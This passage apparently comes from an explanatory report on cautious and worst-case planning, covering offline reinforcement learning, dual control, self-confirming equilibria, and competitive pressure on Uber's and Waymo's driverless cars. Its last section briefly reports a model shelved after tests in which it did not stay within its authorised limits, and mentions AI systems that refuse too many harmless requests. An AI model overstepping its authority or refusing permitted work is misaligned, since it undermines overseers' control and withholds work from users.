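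Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic program approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it is given while staying within the recorded data over the long run. Copying the recordings step by step isn't enough to stay within the data, because a copied action may lead to a state where the recording stopped.

How well agents do with wrong rewards depends on the data they learn from. All the half-cheetah's recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. Agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded policy or a copy of it. The hopper's and walker's medium-replay data contain many different ways of staying upright, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true ones. Wide coverage can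 hurt an agent whose reward is wrong, even though it gives an agent with the right reward more to choose from.

The survival instinct may account for some of the gains in the penalty test. Li and colleagues found a strong link between the length and the quality of recordings in the hopper's medium and random data, and a penalty roughly doubled NEUBAY's score on both. But the walker's medium data have the same link, and a penalty of 0.2 cut the score there from 106.4 to 77.9. If the explanation is right for the hopper, part of the apparent benefit of pessimism comes from recordings that stop when the robot falls.

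Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing offline programs with wrong rewards as well as true ones. A program that scores 90 with the true rewards and 85 with every reward set to zero gets most of its score from the recorded data. They also see a practical use for this effect in safety. In one set of tests, they deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and trained ordinary pessimistic programs on the rest. In most tasks, the programs did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, though Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. Tasks that involved moving in a circle remained difficult.

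The same tendency can work against the designer. If a delivery company's records came only from drivers who sped, a pessimistic program would have a reason to speed even if its reward penalised speeding. Li and colleagues warn that when the data is biased against what the user wants, even a correct reward may not produce the intended behaviour.

### Average scores and rare harm

All these scores are averages, so they barely reflect the rare disasters that worst-case planning is meant to prevent. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while another scores 81 except in one run in 1,000, when it wrecks the robot and scores 0. The second policy averages about 80.9, so it scores higher on the benchmark. For most tasks, Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY six times and ran each policy for 20 episodes. Such an accident would have only an 11 per cent chance of occurring in those 120 episodes.

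An average also doesn't show how much results vary from one training run to the next. On the walker's medium data, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0. CBOP, a program that combines Bayesian estimates with a penalty, averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who had to rely on a single training run might prefer CBOP.

A simulated robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, and the next episode starts with an undamaged robot. The benchmarks therefore measure the performance lost to pessimism much better than the damage it prevents. Ni and colleagues accept that designers may want to restore penalties where safety is critical.

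### Tuning the pessimism level on the test

Researchers also commonly choose the pessimism level by running policies in the true environment and keeping the setting that scores best, which a designer with only recorded data can't do. Ni and colleagues say that NEUBAY and the programs they compared it with were tuned this way. NEUBAY has no penalty to tune, but they still chose two other settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment.

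In the penalty test, a designer who had to use one λ for all 12 of D4RL's walking and running datasets could average at most 80.4, with λ = 0.2. Picking the best of the five values separately for each dataset would raise the average to 86.8, higher than the best pessimistic program's 83.6. Choosing λ after seeing the scores therefore adds about 6 points, while raising a single shared λ from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.3.

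Some of those 6 points are luck. Scores vary between training runs, so the highest of five tends to be an overestimate, like the predicted value of the top-ranked plan among a hundred. The rest is a real gain, but the designer can get it only by testing policies first. If those tests are dangerous, the designer has to guess λ, and a guess that is too high or too low can greatly reduce the score. On the hopper's medium-replay data, λ = 5 cut the score from 110.6 to 28.8, while on its medium data, λ = 0 scored about half as much as λ = 0.2.

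Ni and colleagues suggest choosing settings by testing them in the learned models instead of the true environment. This would avoid dangerous trials, but a policy that exploits an error shared by all the models would still score well.

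## Does caution wear off with experience?

Caution wears off if a planner keeps getting evidence about the actions it avoids. It can last indefinitely if the planner can get that evidence only by taking those actions. The warehouse robot described earlier is stuck with its old grip for this reason. Control engineers have known since the 1960s of a worse case, in which a controller's caution makes it more uncertain, which in turn makes it more cautious.

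### The turn-off phenomenon

Suppose the boat's autopilot has to turn the boat by w degrees at each step. A rudder command of size u turns it by b times u, and the waves add a random push with a variance of 1. The autopilot has an estimate of b, written b̂, and a variance p that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Like the averaging autopilot described earlier, it chooses the command that minimises the expected squared error of the next step:

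$$(w - \hat b u)^2 + p u^2 + 1, \qquad u = \frac{\hat b\, w}{\hat b^2 + p}$$

Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls this a cautious controller, because a larger p makes the command smaller.

Each command also provides evidence about b. Using the update rule in Klenske and Hennig's *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a command of size u reduces the variance from p to p/(1 + u²p). But the rudder's strength may drift as the boat's speed and load change, which adds some amount d to the variance at every step:

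$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{p}{1 + u^2 p} + d$$

A small command barely turns the boat, so the waves hide its effect. If the drift adds more variance than the command removes, the next command will be even smaller. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*, a name that dates back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

With w = 1, b̂ held at 1 and p starting at 1, the commands are:

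| Drift per step (d) | First three commands | Long-run command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.56, 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.29 | 0 |

If the rudder never changes, caution wears off and the command reaches 0.86 after ten steps. At a drift of 0.5, the autopilot eventually sends less than half its original command. In this example a cautious command always reduces the variance by less than 1, so with a drift of 1 or more the variance grows without limit and the command shrinks towards zero.

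This autopilot averages over the possible values of b, so the trap is not limited to worst-case rules. The autopilot falls into it because it looks only one step ahead and places no value on what a command would reveal. Klenske and Hennig point out that the formula is optimal for the last step of any plan, when no later decision could benefit from the new evidence.

Holding b̂ at 1 makes the decline look smoother than it would be in practice. The estimate changes with every observation, and a large enough change may make the controller act again. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023) describes turn-off as dampening the control signal during some periods. Ritschel concludes that cautious controllers suit systems whose properties are constant or nearly so, but not time-varying systems in general.

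### When a worst-case planner turns off

The worst-case autopilot described earlier can get stuck even if the rudder never changes. Once its uncertainty set includes a rudder that works backwards, it sends no command, so it gets no evidence about b and the set never shrinks. An averaging autopilot with a positive estimate would keep sending small commands and eventually learn how strong the rudder is.

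Planning further ahead doesn't necessarily help the worst-case autopilot. If b could be anything from −0.1 to 2.1, it could be 0, meaning the rudder does nothing. Under that model, every plan leads to the same heading errors as inaction, so no plan, including one that tests the rudder, can have a better worst case than inaction. The hospital's untested drug posed the same problem.

The result changes if the autopilot knows that the rudder works but not which way it turns the boat. Suppose the boat is 10 degrees off course and would stay there if left alone. Each unit of command turns it exactly one degree, with left and right equally likely to be the rudder's direction, and there are no waves. A command of size u then gives an expected squared error of 100 + u², so an averaging planner that looks one step ahead never sends one.

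A planner that looks two steps ahead adds up the squared errors of both steps. Doing nothing twice gives a total of 200. If the planner sends a command of 1, the error becomes 9 or 11 degrees, depending on which way the rudder works. The planner then knows the direction and can remove the error with the second command. The total is 81 or 121, averaging 101. A worst-case planner would also test the rudder, because even the worse total, 121, is less than 200.

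### Dual control

A command can both move a system and provide information about it. *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020) calls these the "directing" and "probing" effects. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* in 1960 for planning that accounts for both. When Klenske and Hennig computed the expected cost of the first command in a two-step problem with noise, the cost was lowest for commands on either side of zero. The planner should therefore act even when its one-step formula gives a command near zero.

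The exact solution is rarely available because, as Ritschel explains, the computation rises drastically with the number of unknowns and the length of the plan. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) calls the optimal problem computationally intractable. Engineers usually start with a cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel lists several ways to do this, such as setting a minimum size for commands, limiting the variance, adding a test signal or rewarding the controller for reducing its uncertainty.

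Dey and Moore (1997), in *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*, describe a version by Milito and colleagues that can give the controller credit for half of its expected squared prediction error. The variance then counts for only half as much, and the command becomes:

$$u = \frac{\hat b\, w}{\hat b^2 + p/2}$$

In the boat example, again with b̂ held at 1, three controllers would settle at these commands and expected squared errors (leaving out the error from the waves, which no command can prevent):

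| Controller | Command at d = 0.5 | Error | Command at d = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Cautious | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Counts half the variance | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Doing nothing would give an error of 1.00. The cautious controller makes the best choice at each step given the information it has, but the third controller does modestly better in the long run because it has more information. Ignoring uncertainty is no better than doing nothing at d = 0.5 and is worse at d = 1.

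Probing isn't always worthwhile. In a simulated batch process in *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019), a dual controller and a controller that only learned from whatever happened both came very close to the best possible performance. In some problems, commands don't affect how much the controller will know later. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem that, for linear systems with squared costs, a controller can treat its best estimates as certain if and only if its commands do not affect the variance of those estimates.

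In other cases the uncertainty is large and the controller has to learn while the machine is running. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) summarises work on dual controllers for helicopter vibration and for aircraft flutter, a vibration whose properties the controller could identify during flight. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) compares a cautious controller with a dual one on a simplified model of the helicopter problem.

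### What probing risks

A test that goes wrong may leave the system in a state it cannot recover from. Klenske and Hennig contrast a learner that can restart with one that controls a single, ongoing trial. The second can't count on returning to a familiar state, so it has to explore carefully to avoid disaster.

Waiting can make a test more dangerous. Suppose a boat's heading error grows by 20 per cent a step and its rudder can remove at most one degree at a time, so the autopilot can recover only from errors below five degrees. Suppose also that the autopilot doesn't know which way the rudder works, and that the waves would hide the effect of anything less than a full command. If it guesses wrong, the error grows by 20 per cent plus one degree, so it can test the rudder safely only while the error is below about 3.3 degrees. If the boat starts one degree off course, the last safe time to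 test is after six steps, whereas an autopilot that understood its rudder could wait eight steps before correcting. A cautious autopilot that waited more than six steps would then be right that testing is unsafe, but its own delay would have made it so.

Some designs limit the danger by keeping the system stable while they explore. The controller in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) aims to reduce uncertainty about the parameters that matter most for control, while stabilising the system under every model that could be correct. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) plans the exploration in advance to guarantee a minimum amount of information. In simulation, the resulting controller outperformed one designed for the initial uncertainty. But if errors grow quickly and the range of possible models is wide, there may be no controller that stabilises the system under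 all of them.

In some problems the best worst-case planner never probes. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system whose error is multiplied at each step by an unknown constant a between −Δ and Δ. The controller can add any correction and knows exactly what effect it will have. A disturbance of up to 1 in either direction then changes the error. Ho proves that the smallest peak error any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

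Suppose Δ = 3 and the error starts at zero. A disturbance pushes it to 1. This reveals nothing about a, because a was multiplied by zero. The right direction for a correction is still unknown, so the controller does nothing, and the error may reach 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. But an error of 4 is possible only if a is exactly 3, so the controller can then use that value to keep every later error within 1. A test push of 0.5 at the start would also have revealed nothing about a, and the error could have reached 1.5 and then 5.5.

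Caution wears off here because the unknown a multiplies the error, so the planner can estimate a from the same error growth that endangers the system. In the turn-off example, the unknown b multiplies the command, so a planner that sends no commands learns nothing about b. Similarly, watching a boat drift off course for an hour gives good evidence of how fast its error grows, but none about whether its rudder works.

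Ho's result also depends on *a* staying constant and on judging the controller by its single largest error. If *a* could change at every step, no controller could guarantee any limit on the error once Δ reached 1. Ho notes that when losses are added up over time, the best worst-case policy may probe, since a temporary loss can prevent larger losses later. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) describes its worst-case controllers as dual controllers, which both control a system and probe it to learn how it behaves, so the maximin rule doesn't by itself rule out experiments.

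### Habits that nothing contradicts

Economists have studied the same trap in people who play a game many times against strangers. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's choice is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs, but they may be wrong about choices they never make. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) covers the case where players also dislike not knowing the odds.

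In their main example, a player can take a safe payment, here set at 1.2, or play one of two guessing games. In each game she calls heads or tails and tries to match an opponent's choice. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, while the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. Suppose the opponents in fact choose heads half the time, so the games pay 1.5 and 2 on average. A player who judges each choice by its worst expected payoff could settle into any of three habits:

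| Habit | Average payoff | Worst expected payoff, low stakes | Worst expected payoff, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payment | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low stakes | 1.5 | 1.5 (known) | 0 |
| High stakes | 2 | 1 | 2 (known) |

A player who always takes the safe payment never learns how her opponents play. For all she knows, they might nearly always choose the side she doesn't call, so she has no reason to change. A Bayesian player would always choose high stakes. Whatever probability she gives to heads, she thinks the likelier side has at least a one-half chance, so she expects to earn at least 2 by calling it.

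Battigalli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general if players can observe their own payoffs. Any habit that can last among players with some level of aversion to unknown odds can also last among players with more. After enough rounds, a player knows the average payoff of her usual choice, so her attitude to unknown odds no longer affects how she values it. More aversion only lowers the value she places on choices she hasn't tried.

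Players can get stuck without being strict worst-case reasoners. In a second example, stopping yields 1 and continuing may lead to a guessing game that yields 4 or 0. A player thinks it equally likely that all opponents choose heads or that all choose tails. Her value for continuing is 4/2^α, where α measures her aversion to unknown odds. At α = 1, which means no aversion, the value is 2 and she continues. At α = 2 it falls to 1, the same as stopping, and she may stop permanently.

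The theorem shows which habits could last, but not which ones people will adopt. It assumes that players consider only the current round, like the autopilot that looks one step ahead. A player who valued information might try the high-stakes game for a while, although the worst-case planner in the 100-round example refused even a five-round trial. The main example also excludes randomising. If the player tossed a fair coin to choose her call, she would match half the time whatever her opponents did. The high-stakes game would then guarantee her an average of 2, so even a worst-case player would choose it.

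### Evidence that arrives without acting

Battigalli and colleagues also show that these habits cannot last if what a player learns about the others doesn't depend on her own choice. Every kind of self-confirming equilibrium then becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best against what the others really do. If a screen showed the results of all the guessing games, the player who took the safe payment would see that opponents chose heads half the time. She would then switch to high stakes, however much she disliked unknown odds.

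A planner can get such evidence from a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, and its caution then wears off for the actions the mentor takes. It can also use other machines' records. If other robots had tried the new grip ten times with the same average result, the warehouse robot would switch without taking any risk itself. But if every robot in the warehouse used the same worst-case planner, none of them would have tried the grip. Sharing records helps only if some robots behave differently, or if the designer makes a few of them experiment where a dropped parcel does little harm.

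Simulation is a less reliable source of evidence. If a planner simulates the boat using its own uncertainty set, the rudder will work backwards in some runs and forwards in others, and the planner will be as uncertain as before. The simulator can reduce this uncertainty only if it contains information the planner lacks, such as measurements from a test tank.

The evidence also has to stay current as the world changes. Suppose a sister boat has a rudder that drifts in the same way, and its crew sends a command of 1 at every step and shares the results. At a drift of 0.5, the cautious autopilot's own command would never fall below 0.50, compared with 0.23 without the shared results. At a drift of 1, it would stay above 0.38 instead of shrinking to zero. If the crew stopped sharing, the autopilot's command would start to shrink again, however many years of records it had.

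## Does competition shrink the uncertainty set?

Competition gives companies a reason to make their machines less cautious, because customers notice needless stops but rarely see the accidents that stopping prevents. Uber and Waymo both made their driverless cars less cautious to get smoother or more useful driving, but there is no good evidence that either did so because a rival had. When Uber later restored some of the caution, it reported no increase in false alarms.

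### How the argument works

The argument is that competition shrinks the uncertainty set because people see the drawbacks of caution every day but seldom see the harm it prevents. One number, the pessimism level, controls both, so a company that lowers it would gain customers, and its rivals would then lower theirs to keep up.

Suppose a taxi company's driverless cars make 20,000 trips a day. With a cautious setting, one trip in 100 includes a needless stop and one in 10 million ends in a serious crash. A bold setting cuts needless stops to one trip in 500 but doubles the risk of a serious crash:

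| | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops in a month | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Expected serious crashes in a month | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a month without a serious crash | 94% | 89% |
| Chance of a year without a serious crash | 48% | 23% |

The company can be sure within a month that the bold setting prevents thousands of stops, but it would need roughly a decade of its own crash records to be fairly sure that the setting had doubled the risk of a crash.

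Now suppose that two such companies compete for the same passengers. Each company's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both companies' settings:

| | Rival stays cautious | Rival turns bold |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays cautious | 10 | 5 |
| Company turns bold | 14 | 8 |

Each company earns more by turning bold, whatever its rival does. But if both turn bold, each earns 8 million instead of 10 million, and their passengers are in more danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who tune the pessimism level for the best benchmark score have a similar incentive, since rare accidents barely affect average scores.

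### Where the argument could fail

The difference in visibility arises only when the harm is rare. If the bold setting also caused a near miss every day, the company could measure the danger within weeks.

Cohen and Hutter's β controls both usefulness and safety, and a small reduction in it can make a planner switch from a known action to a new one. Other systems may not have a single number that controls both. A driverless car has many settings, and a better world model can reduce both needless stops and crashes. Competition may push companies to build better models, which is a good reason for an uncertainty set to shrink. The danger is that a company will narrow the set without new evidence that the models it removes are wrong.

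Another assumption is that a less cautious company gains customers and keeps the profit. Liability could change this. In the second table, if turning bold added more than 4 million dollars a year in damages, fines or insurance, each company would earn more by staying cautious whatever its rival did. Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

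Audits could find the extra risk before it causes a crash. An auditor might test the software on thousands of simulated emergencies or count near misses. Customers who pay for reliability could also reverse the incentive. A hospital that hires cars to move patients might choose a slower service with a better safety record, which would give rivals a reason to copy the cautious company.

A rule that binds every company would stop companies from undercutting a cautious rival. The two companies would then be comparing 10 million each with 8 million each, so both might welcome the rule. But if the regulator set the minimum caution too high, every company would be overconservative, and no competitor could show that a less cautious car was just as safe.

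### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go. It also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained the cars' human operators to expect this.

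The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, and the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

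After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gently. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who wrote that more cautious software slams on the brakes more often when it doesn't need to, making the ride safer but less comfortable. Lee also reported that Uber was rushing to meet an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. This fits the idea that commercial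 pressure reduces caution, but the account is second-hand, and a deadline doesn't prove that Uber was responding to a rival.

A rough estimate from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only modestly. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph, but the limit on how fast the braking could increase would have kept the impact speed between about 30 and 35 mph. In Uber's later simulation of the crash, newer software predicted her path correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision.

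Uber's software failed much as a worst-case planner would if its uncertainty set were too narrow, although it was not a worst-case planner. Until just before the crash, it treated each new label for the pedestrian as if that label settled where she would go. A worst-case planner that included the possibility of her continuing across the road would have slowed down seconds earlier. It might also have slowed down for many people only standing beside the road, which Uber wanted to avoid.

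The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system while she was distracted by her phone, rather than the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

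The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. It objected to Uber combining the delay with a rule against braking hard just to soften an unavoidable collision, because this left fewer safeguards if the operator wasn't paying attention. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

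After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there. Uber gradually removed the delay, let the brakes act even when they could only soften a collision, and allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. It also solved the interference problem, so Volvo's system could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the delay. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where sudden hazards require less braking than they do at 45 mph. This suggests that Uber could have been more cautious in some conditions with little downside, but it doesn't show that the original trade-off was unnecessary on faster roads.

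### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was much more open about making its cars less cautious. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that once waited for everyone else at a stop sign but now change lanes in tunnels and move off quickly at green lights. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

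One of Ludwick's examples is a delivery truck blocking a lane. The road rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would usually cross the line to pass the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. A car that always refused to cross would avoid one danger but leave the drivers queued behind it to decide whether to overtake.

Bindley also interviewed a frequent passenger who used to avoid taking Waymo's cars downtown, where she once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She now takes them there without hesitation. This is what we would expect from customers if the competition argument is right, though it is one person's experience. A pedestrian was less pleased with the change after a car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

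In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because state law, which was about to change, didn't let officers cite a car without a driver. A gap like this makes liability a weaker check on a company's choices, even if it has little effect on what the company would pay after a serious crash.

Waymo therefore had a commercial reason to make its cars less cautious, and at least one customer rewarded it. But Ludwick explained the change by saying that the cars had to cope with San Francisco's traffic. He didn't say that Waymo was responding to a less cautious competitor, and Bindley doesn't report that any competitor followed Waymo. The case supports the idea that the need to be useful creates pressure to reduce caution, which could affect even a company with no rivals.

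### The school-bus investigations

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

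NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car that had stopped for a school bus might then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. In November, Waymo released a fix so that the cars no longer prioritised clearing the road over waiting for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo said that no collisions had resulted from the fault.

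The school-bus failures and the new driving style appeared at about the same time, and both involved an effort to avoid obstructing traffic. Wilkins's *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* mentions them together but doesn't show that one caused the other. The recall report doesn't mention assertive driving. It says that the feature for priority vehicles predated the change in prediction and caused this problem only after that change. The report is Waymo's account, so it doesn't rule out a link, but nobody has demonstrated one. Investigators could test for a link by replaying the encounters in simulation with the assertive features turned off.

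Waymo's response to the school district in Austin, Texas, is better evidence of how much it valued keeping its cars running. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were operating. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more violations after the November update.

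In a later case, on 12 January 2026, the car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

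Other causes are still unclear. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

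Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. CBS News quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that the Austin district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. That total doesn't show which is safer, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

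### Has safety suffered?

Waymo's crash statistics do not suggest that its cars have become more dangerous overall. In December 2025, Bindley reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives a figure of 95 per cent for all driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Crashes causing any injury were 82 per cent less common than for human drivers.

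Both sets of figures are cumulative, so they mix miles driven before and after the change in style. If the assertive cars had been much more dangerous, the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers should have narrowed as the newer miles were added. But there were too few serious crashes to reveal a modest change. Waymo estimates its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. If that is a reduction of 95 per cent, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. One or two more crashes would have changed the percentage noticeably. The figures also come from Waymo and depend on how it estimates the human crash rate.

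An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covers a period that ended before the change. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The data run from 2021 to 2024, according to Clubic, so they provide a baseline for the assertive cars. Only a second study covering 2025 and 2026 could show whether the crash rate had changed.

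The crowd robot described earlier is still the clearest case of a planner becoming less cautious without losing safety. Its designers improved its model of how people move instead of raising the level of risk it could accept.

Treating caution as a single setting can be misleading, because making a car more cautious about one hazard may make it less safe if avoiding that hazard sends it towards another. In a recall report on its freeway driving software, published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo says that its cars sometimes entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The designer has to include both hazards in the model and weigh them against each other.

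The freeway problem also led to a penalty that could discourage companies from taking too much risk. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy. It had reported no collisions or injuries in closed freeway lanes, so the regulator acted before the risk caused a serious accident, whereas Uber's long suspension came only after somebody had died.

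### AI developers

Companies that build general-purpose AI face a similar conflict between caution and competition, but they resolve it mainly through decisions about training and release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is more direct evidence for the competition argument than either driving case, because the new policy makes the company's caution depend on its rivals' progress.

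OpenAI's decision later that year suggests the opposite. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The tests revealed a possible harm before any customer encountered it, which weakens the first step of the competition argument. But a company that runs its own tests also decides which results are bad enough to delay a release, and competition could still influence that decision.

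Both decisions concern caution in general and involve no uncertainty set. No developer appears to have said publicly that any of its deployed general-purpose AI systems plans for the worst case over a set of world models. Most such systems are built around language models, which developers train to predict text and then adjust using feedback. These systems can refuse too many harmless requests, but a refusal may come from training or a separate filter and isn't evidence of a maximin calculation.

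If a developer did deploy a practical version of Cohen and Hutter's agent, competition would create the same pressure to lower its pessimism level, β, as it does for a car. A tiny reduction in β can remove the agent's safety guarantee, but users probably wouldn't notice, except perhaps that the agent asked for help less often. An outside auditor would therefore have to check β directly.
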